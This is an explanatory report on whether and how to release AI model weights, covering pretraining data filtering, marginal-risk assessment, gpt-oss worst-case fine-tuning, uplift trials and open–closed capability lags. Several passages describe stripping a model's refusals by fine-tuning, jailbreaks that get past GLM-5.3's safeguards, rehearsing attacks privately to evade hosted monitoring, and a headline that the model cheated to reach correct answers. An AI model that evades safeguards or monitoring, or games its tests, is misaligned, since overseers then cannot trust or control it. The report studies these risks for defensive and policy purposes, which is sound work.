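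To measure the effect safely, O'Brien and colleagues used exam questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Many of the original questions were too easy to guess. Choosing the longest of the four answers was right 46 per cent of the time, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also tested the models in a harder format that didn't show the choices side by side, and the filtered models did about as well as chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

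The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best post-training methods. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the other protections.

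This is a large improvement, but O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Their longest attacks took about 17 hours on two processors. They expect getting good training material to be the greater obstacle, because the harmless dataset and tests they borrowed had cost other researchers over $200,000 to make. Nobody has established how much a wrongdoer would need to spend on a dangerous dataset.

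### When the user supplies the missing information

A model can use information it never learned if the request contains it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics, prevented them from doing well. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the text.

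O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this weakness may be limited, because a model adds little if the user can already find the right document and read it directly. But a capable model may explain a paper that the user could not follow, or search for sources itself. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search better than beginners, so a model without background knowledge may also search badly, but they know of no test of this in large models. Filtering therefore probably protects best against knowledge that is hard to find or that people must assemble from many places.

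Filtering also works better for some dangers than for others. O'Brien and colleagues think it suits precise knowledge found in relatively few documents, such as laboratory methods. Removing abusive text has not reliably made models less willing to produce abuse, perhaps because producing it takes no special knowledge. Hacking is also difficult to address this way, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Meta rated Muse Spark high risk in biology and chemistry, so filtering would at least have addressed a kind of danger it suits.

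### Does filtering work in larger models?

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a useful article could stay in the training data without its few unwanted passages. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. For whole-document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on medical exams.

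Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for developers of large models. However, the tested models reached only 1.8 billion parameters, compared with Muse Spark Open's 816 billion, and medicine was only a stand-in for dangerous subjects. Casper and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that larger models may need stricter filtering because they can learn from the few dangerous passages a filter misses.

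Results from AI companies are mixed. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained models at Anthropic on data without material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filtering reduced accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33 per cent relative to random guessing, without harming useful abilities. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's filtering of the gpt-oss training data was ineffective. A developer's claim to have filtered its data is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the developer also publishes how much harmful knowledge remains in the model.

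### Why a formerly closed model has fewer options

The developer of a closed model may have left dual-use biology in the training data because customers in medicine and research value it. The developer cannot simply delete this knowledge before publishing the weights, because a model doesn't store each fact in a separate place. "Unlearning" methods train a finished model to lose selected knowledge, but Tse and colleagues report that these methods tend to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so a little further training brings it back.

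The reliable solution is to filter the data and retrain the model from scratch. At the ratio of filtering to training compute in *Deep Ignorance*, filtering the data for gpt-oss-120b would take about 17,000 processor-hours, but OpenAI would then have to repeat the 2.1 million processor-hours of training. If a formerly closed model were retrained this way, the new model would also lack the original's record of hosted use.

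Developers can also suppress the knowledge in the existing model and then train a new model on its outputs. The new model learns the permitted abilities without acquiring the suppressed knowledge. According to O'Brien and colleagues, researchers have tried this only with models of up to 500 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the size of Muse Spark Open.

Changes made late in training seem to work better on a model's tendencies than on its knowledge. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding texts about well-behaved AI to the last 10 per cent of a model's initial training produced most of the benefit of adding them throughout, and that the effect lasted through the usual safety training. A developer that had kept a checkpoint from late in training could try something similar before opening a model. This might make the published model better behaved in ordinary use, but it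 would not remove what the model had learned earlier. It is also much harder for the effect to survive an attack than a developer's safety training.

Developers that expect to open a future model can prepare for this during training. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a training method that directs each kind of dangerous knowledge into its own section of the model. The developer can switch these sections on for trusted users and off for everyone else. It could therefore offer the complete model as a hosted service and later publish the weights with the dangerous sections removed, without training a second model.

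In experiments with models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, a single model built this way behaved much like several models, each trained on differently filtered data. Anthropic, which worked on the method, cautions that it has not tried the method on a leading model and has measured only how well the models predict text, not their performance on real tasks. Some dangerous abilities may also be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them.

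The same plan is simpler with a filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a host could let the model consult a database of the sensitive material when answering trusted users. If the developer later opened the model, it could keep the database on its own servers. Biologists who relied on the database would have to remain customers or find the information elsewhere.

### What the weights can reveal

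Published weights may also expose material that the developer never meant to publish. Language models can memorise passages of their training data, especially those that appear many times, and may repeat them word for word. The memorised text could include someone's address, a licensed book or a confidential document that entered the data by mistake.

A host can reduce this risk by blocking long copied passages and limiting how many requests each user makes. Neither limit applies to someone who has the weights. They can also use the model's next-word probabilities to help check whether a text was in the training data. If the model assigns a private letter much higher probability than similar letters, it may have been trained on that letter. This check can help people who suspect that a company misused their work, as well as people looking for others' secrets.

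Opening a formerly closed model may carry greater privacy and copyright risks than releasing one that was always meant to be public, because the developer may have trained it on customers' conversations or on articles licensed for a service that would block copying. Before releasing the weights, the developer would need to check whether its agreements with customers and publishers allow this, and test how much private or licensed text people can extract from the model. If someone later asks for their personal details to be removed, the developer can block them in its own service but not in copies that others hold.

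Outsiders may also learn about a company's closed models by studying one it has opened. Some attacks carry over from open models to closed ones, as happened with GPT-4, and this is more likely when the two models share training data, safety training or a common ancestor. Muse Spark Open is therefore probably a better guide to Meta's closed models than an unrelated open model. An attacker could practise on it in private and try only the most promising methods on a hosted model. This would make monitoring less useful, because the host would see a few successful attempts instead of many failures.

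How much an attacker would gain depends on how closely the models are related. Meta could reduce the danger by training its closed models differently, and the filters on those models would still give some protection. Meta could also use the relationship defensively. Tse and colleagues suggest studying abuse of hosted models for clues about how people misuse similar open ones. A developer that still hosts an opened model is well placed to do this, although people with something to hide will probably prefer a private copy.

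### What outside researchers gain

Access to a model's weights lets attackers remove its safeguards, but it also lets researchers discover how weak those safeguards are. Hossain and colleagues could not have run their comparison through an ordinary API, because they had to change the models and their internal workings. They obtained the weights of the five defended models from the defences' developers, which allowed them to check the developers' claims and find that one defence had removed much of the model's ability.

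Outsiders can also examine how a model reaches its answers. Casper and colleagues report that DeepSeek's release of its open-weight model R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the best then available. O'Brien and colleagues published their own filtered and unfiltered models so that others could compare them. Since the models differ mainly in their training data, researchers can study how a model that never learned something differs internally from one that learned it but doesn't reveal it. This research could give developers better methods for models they have already trained.

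Some experiments need weights from an earlier stage of training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a step between initial training and safety training, in which they trained models on documents about how the models should behave. Two models with the same safety training could then adopt different values, depending on the documents. To repeat this on another company's model, researchers would need its weights from before safety training. xAI published Grok-1 in roughly that state, so it suits this kind of work. When a developer publishes only the finished version, only its own staff can run such experiments on that model.

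Open weights also help people who build defences. A hospital or power company can use a model to search its software for weaknesses without sending the code elsewhere, and can keep using the model if an attack cuts off its internet connection. Developers can train specialised versions for security work that a closed model might refuse to do.

Developers have used this freedom on a large scale, sharing over 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen by August 2025, according to AI Frontiers. Most of these versions probably have nothing to do with safety, but Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have modified specifically to disable safeguards. These counts don't show whether the benefits outweigh the harm, because one dangerous version or one important discovery could matter more than thousands of harmless versions.

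Large models are harder to study. Hossain and colleagues ran their full set of tests only on models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Muse Spark Open has about 100 times that number, so few university laboratories could test it as thoroughly. Well-funded companies and government institutes could, and they would no longer need Meta's permission.

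## How can a developer judge how much risk a release adds?

Attackers can remove an open model's refusals, so a developer considering a release has to ask what they could do with the model that was impossible or harder before. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools. A model that can only repeat a virology textbook adds little risk because the textbook already exists, but one that can tell a beginner why an experiment failed may add much more.

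### Six steps for each kind of misuse

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose a method for assessing marginal risk. A developer goes through six steps separately for each kind of misuse:

1. Identify the threat: what the misuse is, how someone would carry it out, and who would have the motive and resources.
2. Establish the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm occurs without open models.
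3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters or laws against distributing abusive images.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, after allowing for what already exists.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk, since defenders adapt too.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues assessed how much risk open models add in two cases. They judged the added risk from hacking to be low, because hackers had long used automated tools to find weaknesses in software, defenders used the same tools to fix those weaknesses, and there was no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models for this. The added risk was considerable for sexual images of people made without their consent. People had long made such images with editing software, but open models could be fine-tuned to depict a particular person, and others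 could then use the fine-tuned model without any skill. The models ran on ordinary laptops, defence was hard, and there were already real victims.

A developer cannot reuse an old risk assessment for a more capable model. The judgement about hacking dates from early 2024 and assumes that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. By June 2026, Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from public release over cybersecurity concerns, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*.

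The six steps also help explain why experts disagree. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven studies of misuse and found that six left out or only partly covered at least one step. For example, one study found that open models give accurate information about viruses that could cause a pandemic. An expert who checks the existing risk and finds the same information online will be much less alarmed by this result than one who doesn't check.

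Because people can already use the hosted version of a formerly closed model, the added risk of publishing its weights is the difference between what attackers can do with the weights and what they can already do through the hosted service despite its safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that those safeguards work. If attackers can easily get around them, opening the model adds less risk than it seems to.

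Developers are often vague about the first step, which is describing the attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* proposes that they do this before they run any tests, just as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. The description would cover technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Writing it in advance would prevent a developer from testing what a curious student could do and then presenting the result as reassurance about a well-funded group.

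Tse and colleagues point out that when a model's weights are open, a professional team can strip out its safeguards and publish the result for people without those skills to download. A test that gives beginners only the original model would miss this risk.

### An invented example

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at some kind of attack, and 2.0 per cent succeed with existing tools. A developer estimates that 2.6 per cent would succeed with its new model. These numbers are invented, but they show how the method works. Publishing the weights would add six successful attacks a year:

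1,000 × (2.6% − 2.0%) = 6

If another company will publish an equally capable open model in four months, whatever this developer does, attackers will have the same help from then on. The developer's release makes a difference for only a third of the year, so it adds two successful attacks instead of six.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Added successes in a year | If an equal open model arrives after four months |
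|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6 | 2 |
| 2,000 attempts a year | 12 | 4 |
| The new model tempts people into 200 extra attempts | 11.2 | 3.7 |
| 5.0% succeed with the new model | 30 | 10 |
| 2.5% already succeed with existing tools | 1 | 0.3 |

The estimate of added harm is most sensitive to the gap between the two success rates. Doubling the number of attempts only doubles the estimate, but if the existing success rate is 2.5 per cent rather than 2.0, the estimate falls by five-sixths. The gap is also very hard to measure. By a standard calculation, a trial would need almost 10,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 2.0 to 2.6 per cent.

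The expected arrival of a rival model can also greatly change the estimate of added risk, but this is a forecast, and a developer that wants to publish has a reason to believe it. The rival would have to be as useful for this particular crime, not just score as well on general benchmarks. It might also arrive late or stay closed.

The existing success rate is easier to estimate for common crimes than for rare ones. Banks have plenty of records of fraud, for example, but there have been very few biological attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends starting from historical frequencies and incident reports, then having experts review the estimates.

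Finally, the developer needs to know how much harm each successful attack would do. The six extra attacks in the example, a 30 per cent increase, could be petty scams or mass poisonings. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

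*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could before the company published it in August 2025. They imagined an attacker with machine learning expertise, good training software and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one further.

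The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. This reduced its refusals to nearly zero without making it less capable. They then trained one version to do well in biology, using specialist datasets and a web browser, and another on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

They compared the results with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology they used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to estimate the most an attacker could get out of a closed model by evading its safeguards. This estimate is generous to attackers, since the public never had access to that version, and it makes gpt-oss look less significant.

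In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on a test of practical knowledge that specialists rarely write down, but did worse on the other three main tests. It scored about the same as the best open-weight models on most tests but clearly higher on one, which asked models to find errors in unpublished laboratory procedures. Human experts were better at correcting such errors. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing what the best models could do.

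The hacking version improved little. In simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack without hints. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional-level puzzles. An attacker could make that many tries when searching published software for weaknesses, but would probably attract attention when trying to break into a live system.

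The experiment had weaknesses that might have led OpenAI to underestimate the danger. The training dataset was fairly small, the tools were simple, and most of the biology tests substituted harmless questions for dangerous ones. But the researchers did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so those models could have been more dangerous than they appeared, which would make the added risk from gpt-oss smaller.

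The comparison also changed during the work. OpenAI initially used DeepSeek R1-0528 as the main open-weight rival, and outside testers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. After Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, OpenAI added them and found that they were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. The release of these models by other companies lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss, although gpt-oss itself had not become safer.

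OpenAI also asked whether the fine-tuned model reached "High" capability in the company's safety framework, which in biology means giving beginners meaningful help to create known biological threats. Its internal safety group decided that the model did not.

### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to review its methods. In a later account of its external testing, OpenAI explained that it chose a review because repeating the fine-tuning would have taken too many resources. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. For example, it added training data on correcting laboratory procedures and created a new test whose answers were not online.

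METR (2025) found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of METR's urgent recommendations. The review improved the experiment, but it was narrow. Reviewers could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's account of the review. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

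METR's main remaining concern was the definition of "High". OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance but did not reveal them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders could see the scores but not how much higher they would have had to be for OpenAI to call the model too dangerous. This matters because the decision may have been close. The closed model o3 had already beaten the expert standard on three of four biology tests, which made the fourth, on correcting published laboratory procedures, especially important.

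OpenAI's assumptions about the attacker also excluded a plausible route to harm. METR notes that the review did not consider whether a group with more resources than that attacker, such as a biology start-up, might retrain the model extensively for honest purposes and then publish the result. Criminals could then use the improved model without paying for the retraining.

Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. In 2026 Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harmful purposes as a test before release. Meta's rules call for similar tests before an open release, but the company has not published results for Muse Spark Open. Casper and colleagues also want tests to cover other ways of changing a model, such as editing its weights directly or removing parts of it.

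### What a period of closed use can show

The developer of an opened model has records of its hosted use, which OpenAI did not have for gpt-oss. In the invented example, these records would help most in estimating the number of attempts, because they show how many accounts try a given kind of misuse. They also show who uses the model for legitimate work and would benefit from having the weights.

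Misuse can be hard to recognise. Kapoor and colleagues note that a request to find weaknesses in a program could come from a criminal or from the person responsible for fixing it. Rare misuse is also easy to miss. If a developer checks 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds no attempt to make a weapon, it can be about 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. That would still allow up to 30,000 attempts in 100 million conversations. Automated monitoring can search every conversation, but it detects only the kinds of misuse it was designed to recognise.

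The gpt-oss results show how little a developer can learn from such records about a modified model. On a set of detailed questions about creating biological threats, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer. After researchers removed its refusals and trained it further, it scored above the human expert standard of about 20 per cent. A developer that saw only the refusals in its records could easily conclude that the model lacked useful knowledge.

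A developer can learn more from a closed period if it invites people to look for dangers. Z.AI, the Chinese company that helped write Tse and colleagues' framework, did this with its GLM-5.3 model. Approved security partners tested the model under controlled conditions before the company widened access and offered an API. It published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Such partners can try attacks that ordinary users would not, and the developer can still cancel the release if they find something serious.

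### Experiments with people

The most direct evidence of how much a model would help someone in a laboratory comes from uplift trials, in which researchers give some people access to the model and compare them with others who have only the usual tools. High scores on biology tests do not prove that a model would provide such help. Kapoor and colleagues cite two uplift studies from 2024, which found that language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone, though an attack also takes work beyond finding information.

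Hong and colleagues (2026) tested the practical part in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They had 153 beginners attempt laboratory tasks between June and August 2025 that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic material. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either language models or only the internet. About 5.2 per cent of those with the models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet.

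Those percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks. For example, 68.8 per cent of that group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, though this difference could have been due to chance. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

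In the invented example, a factor of 1.4 would raise the success rate from 2.0 to 2.8 per cent and add eight successful attacks a year. At the ends of the range, there would be five fewer successful attacks or 32 more. These figures are only illustrative, because a real attack takes many tasks and success at one does not guarantee success at the next. But they show that the most important number can remain very uncertain even after a careful trial.

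The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists in a few weeks. It is also a reason not to read too much into benchmarks. In OpenAI's tests from the same summer, every model outscored most experts with doctorates on multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, yet in the trial, help from models of that period did not noticeably increase the number of beginners who finished the work.

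The result applies less well to current models, which are more capable and which people have had more practice using. The trial also studied beginners, so it provides little evidence about trained biologists who need help with one difficult step. No comparable laboratory trial with models released in 2026 appears to have been published. A developer that opens a model now can cite Hong and colleagues as evidence about earlier models but would need a new trial to support a claim about its own.

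Other tests are becoming less reassuring as models improve. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes. The same month, the machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

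### How small steps add up

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that it allows total risk to grow without limit. Suppose five companies publish models in turn, each raising the success rate in the invented example by 0.6 percentage points. Each company can truthfully report that it added only six successful attacks a year, but together they have raised the success rate from 2.0 to 5.0 per cent and the number of successful attacks from 20 to 50 a year.

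The problem is worse when companies also assume that their rivals will release similar models. Suppose company A publishes its model in January, and company B would have published an equivalent one in May anyway. A calculates that its release added two successful attacks that year. B calculates that its own release added none, because A's model was already available. Without either release there would have been six fewer attacks, so neither company counts the other four.

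*International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares the danger to that of a frog not noticing that its water is slowly coming to the boil. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects particularly to judging a new open-weight model by earlier ones, because nobody can withdraw the earlier ones if the total risk turns out to be too high. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* rejects the whole idea of marginal risk. It compares AI developers to a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic, and few people would excuse that laboratory on the grounds that others were equally careless.

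Comparisons with competitors can also weaken safeguards directly. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, warns that if one company lowers its standards, many others could follow at once. It adds that a company may be wrong to assume that copying a rival adds no risk. For example, accidents such as harmful medical advice tend to increase with the number of users, even if the models are equally capable. Google DeepMind's safety framework still lets the company consider added risk relative to competitors when it decides on a release, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

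Wallace and colleagues also caution that a series of open releases could gradually reach a dangerous level without any one of them making a clear difference, and they recommend considering absolute as well as marginal risk.

Marginal risk still matters. If an equally dangerous open-weight model is already available, a company that keeps its own model closed prevents little harm and denies honest users the benefits. Calculating marginal risk is a reasonable way to estimate what difference one release makes, but it can't determine how much total risk people should accept, so developers need a separate rule for that.

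### Limits that stay in place

The simplest rule is a fixed capability limit. A developer decides in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous to publish, and keeps that limit no matter how capable other companies' models become. It can then use marginal risk to choose among models below the limit, but not to justify releasing one above it. OpenAI roughly followed this pattern with gpt-oss, testing whether the model reached "High" capability as well as comparing it with its rivals.

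A developer can also measure each release against a fixed baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with a world without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from comparisons with the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers do not consistently state which they use. In the example with five companies, the fifth would report 30 added attacks if it used the original success rate and six if it used the latest. Publishing both numbers would show readers how many attacks the fifth release added and how many all five added together.

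A fixed limit works only if outsiders can tell whether a developer has kept to it. Otherwise, the developer could move the limit whenever a promising model came too close. OpenAI did not publish its thresholds for gpt-oss, which makes compliance hard to check, and the problem is widespread. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave every company it examined less than 25 per cent for defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could verify.

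Tse and colleagues offer the most detailed proposal of 2026 for managing these decisions, sorting models into three zones. A developer may publish a green model if the risk would remain acceptable even with its safeguards removed. The developer should release a yellow model in stages, or only to approved users, while deciding whether to publish the weights. It should suspend the release of a red model, which has crossed a fixed limit for a danger such as biological weapons.

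The limits would be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, so a model could be acceptable as a hosted service but too dangerous to open. The developer would have to retest the model when changing the form of release, and periodically review whether many small increases had made the limits too lenient.

The limits would also depend on how well society can protect itself. For example, a model that knows more about viruses might be tolerable if companies that sell synthetic DNA reliably checked every order. Adjusting limits this way is sensible in principle, but it gives developers another way to justify raising them. Developers should have to show that the protections work before they publish a model whose safety depends on them.

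Tse and colleagues recommend the strictest checks for open-weight models that are more capable than the best closed ones, and only light checks for those well below them. Because this baseline moves as closed models improve, an open-weight model could qualify for light checks while being more dangerous than any model available a year earlier. The proposal's fixed limits would still apply to it, but simplified tests might not detect that it had crossed them.

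Restrictions that only one company follows also have limited value. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish, with hardly any testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous. A careful developer can avoid adding to the harm, but stopping the total from rising requires an agreement among developers or a law.

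## Is a model safer to release once newer models have overtaken it?

Developers often treat a model's age as a reason to open it. OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was weaker than the best closed models, including the company's own GPT-5, which came out two days later, according to AI Frontiers. Musk promised to open each Grok model after its successor, and Meta opened Muse Spark just after announcing two stronger models. The argument for waiting runs as follows:

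1. While the model is closed, the developer finds out what is dangerous about it and can still act.
2. Defenders, such as security teams, get time to prepare for what the model can do.
3. By the time the developer publishes the weights, similar open-weight models already exist, so the release adds little risk.
4. The developer loses little money, because its customers have moved on to a newer model.

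How much safer it is to release a model after newer ones have overtaken it depends mainly on how quickly open models catch up with closed ones and on what people can still do with the older model.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The open–closed lag is the time the best open-weight model takes to match what the best closed model could do. One way to measure it is to choose a performance threshold, note when a closed model first crossed it, and see how much later an open-weight model did. In an example from *How far behind are open models?*, DeepSeek's R1 crossed a threshold 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview. The first model to cross a threshold has often been lucky on the test. If testers run more closed models than open ones, the closed models get more chances to be lucky, and this method overstates the lag.

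The research institute Epoch AI tracks the lag on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025, Epoch put the average lag at three months, or about 7 points. In May 2026, it put the lag at four months, or 8 points, for the period since January.

A single model gives a much rougher figure than an average over many models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out with open weights on 20 April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, had scored 153.5. But the plausible range for K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3. If its true score was at the bottom of that range, GPT-5 had passed it more than eight months before, and if it was at the top, K2.6 was level with the best closed models of the same week. Only some of this uncertainty affects all models alike and so cancels out when they are compared.

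Mozilla reached a similar figure, 4.4 months, from METR's data on the length of the tasks that models can complete. In its fit, that length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. The lag equals 0.8 of a closed model's doubling, so if both trends continued, open models would catch up in less than a year:

0.8 ÷ (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ 11 months

This is a weak forecast. Mozilla describes its calculation as simplified, and Epoch's average moved slightly in the other direction.

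Most measurements give a longer lag for hacking. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares models on 70 short tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.AI published in June, did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. On the longer attacks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

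Epoch AI's hacking index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build a working attack (*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*). In October 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found that Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on this index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, March) and GPT-5.5 (162, April), and caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

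Other testers disagree about whether open models lag furthest in hacking. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from December 2025 in overall ability and a newer one, from February 2026, in hacking. The security firm Lyptus Research measured a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*.

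| Measurement | Skill | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking | 5.7 |
| AISI, models of January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
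| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The last two rows differ less than they appear to, because AISI measures the time between release dates, while Epoch measures back from October. When GLM-5.3 came out in August, it was four to six months behind the closed models on either side of it.

An average also hides large differences between skills. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that, by Z.AI's own figures, GLM-5.3 beat leading closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI at finding known security flaws but trailed them at turning flaws into attacks. In a November test by the firm A Security, GLM-5.3 and another Chinese open-weight model matched or beat five closed models at finding flaws planted in web applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The test included no model from Anthropic,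 and its results depend on A Security's own software. Still, a defender who counts on a six-month lead may have almost none at some tasks.

### What a few months allow

Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights for only two weeks after announcing the model on 14 August. Most of the outside evidence about its dangers came later. CAISI published an assessment on 17 September, and twelve days later Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that simple techniques got around the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. They work with Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but the security company Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of its hacking tasks. The model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's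 *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

By then Z.AI could not change the copies people had downloaded. Two weeks was long enough to look for obvious faults, but too short for several independent groups to test the model and for the developer to act on what they found. Muse Spark was closed for six months, which left far more time for such work.

Defenders with access to a strong closed model can find and fix many software flaws in a few months. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations instead of the public, and Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. In a single Firefox release, Mozilla fixed 271 of the flaws the model had found in the browser. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Mozilla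 said that an elite human researcher could have found any of them, so the model's advantage was speed.

Once a flaw is found, somebody still has to write a fix, test it and install it on every affected machine. The programmer jyn writes in *a year to fix security* that installation is the hard part. A browser updates itself, but a hospital may run equipment whose maker no longer supplies updates. Early access also tends to go to large organisations, whereas any attacker can use comparable weights once somebody publishes them.

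Delaying a model's release gives defenders more time only until another company publishes an equally capable model. If that happens after five months, waiting a year gives defenders no more time than waiting five months. The longer wait may still be sensible for other reasons, such as allowing the developer to finish its tests.

A lead of a few months also helps more against some dangers than others. Security teams can use that time to fix software flaws before attackers find them. Defences against a new virus, such as vaccines, stockpiles and checks on orders of synthetic DNA, take more than half a year to put in place. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests. In Meta's April tests, an open-weight model had already scored higher than Muse Spark on biological threats.

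### An attack on a current browser

An experiment from October 2026 shows that a model well behind the best can still do harm. Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, and the code can reveal the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how researchers at Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could build working exploits in this interval. They gave the model up to 48 hours per attempt in an offline copy of the environment, with only the information public when each version of Firefox came out.

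GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on all six Firefox versions tested, which were released between 17 September and 26 October. A user could have lost files and saved passwords just by opening a prepared web page. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, though the whole Firefox project, including preparation, cost over $100,000. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about the same total spending.

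By that time, closed models had moved 11 points ahead of GLM-5.3 on Epoch's hacking index. This made no difference to the attack, because its target was the browser people were using, not a newer model. The experiment had no real victims, and Ament and colleagues do not say whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

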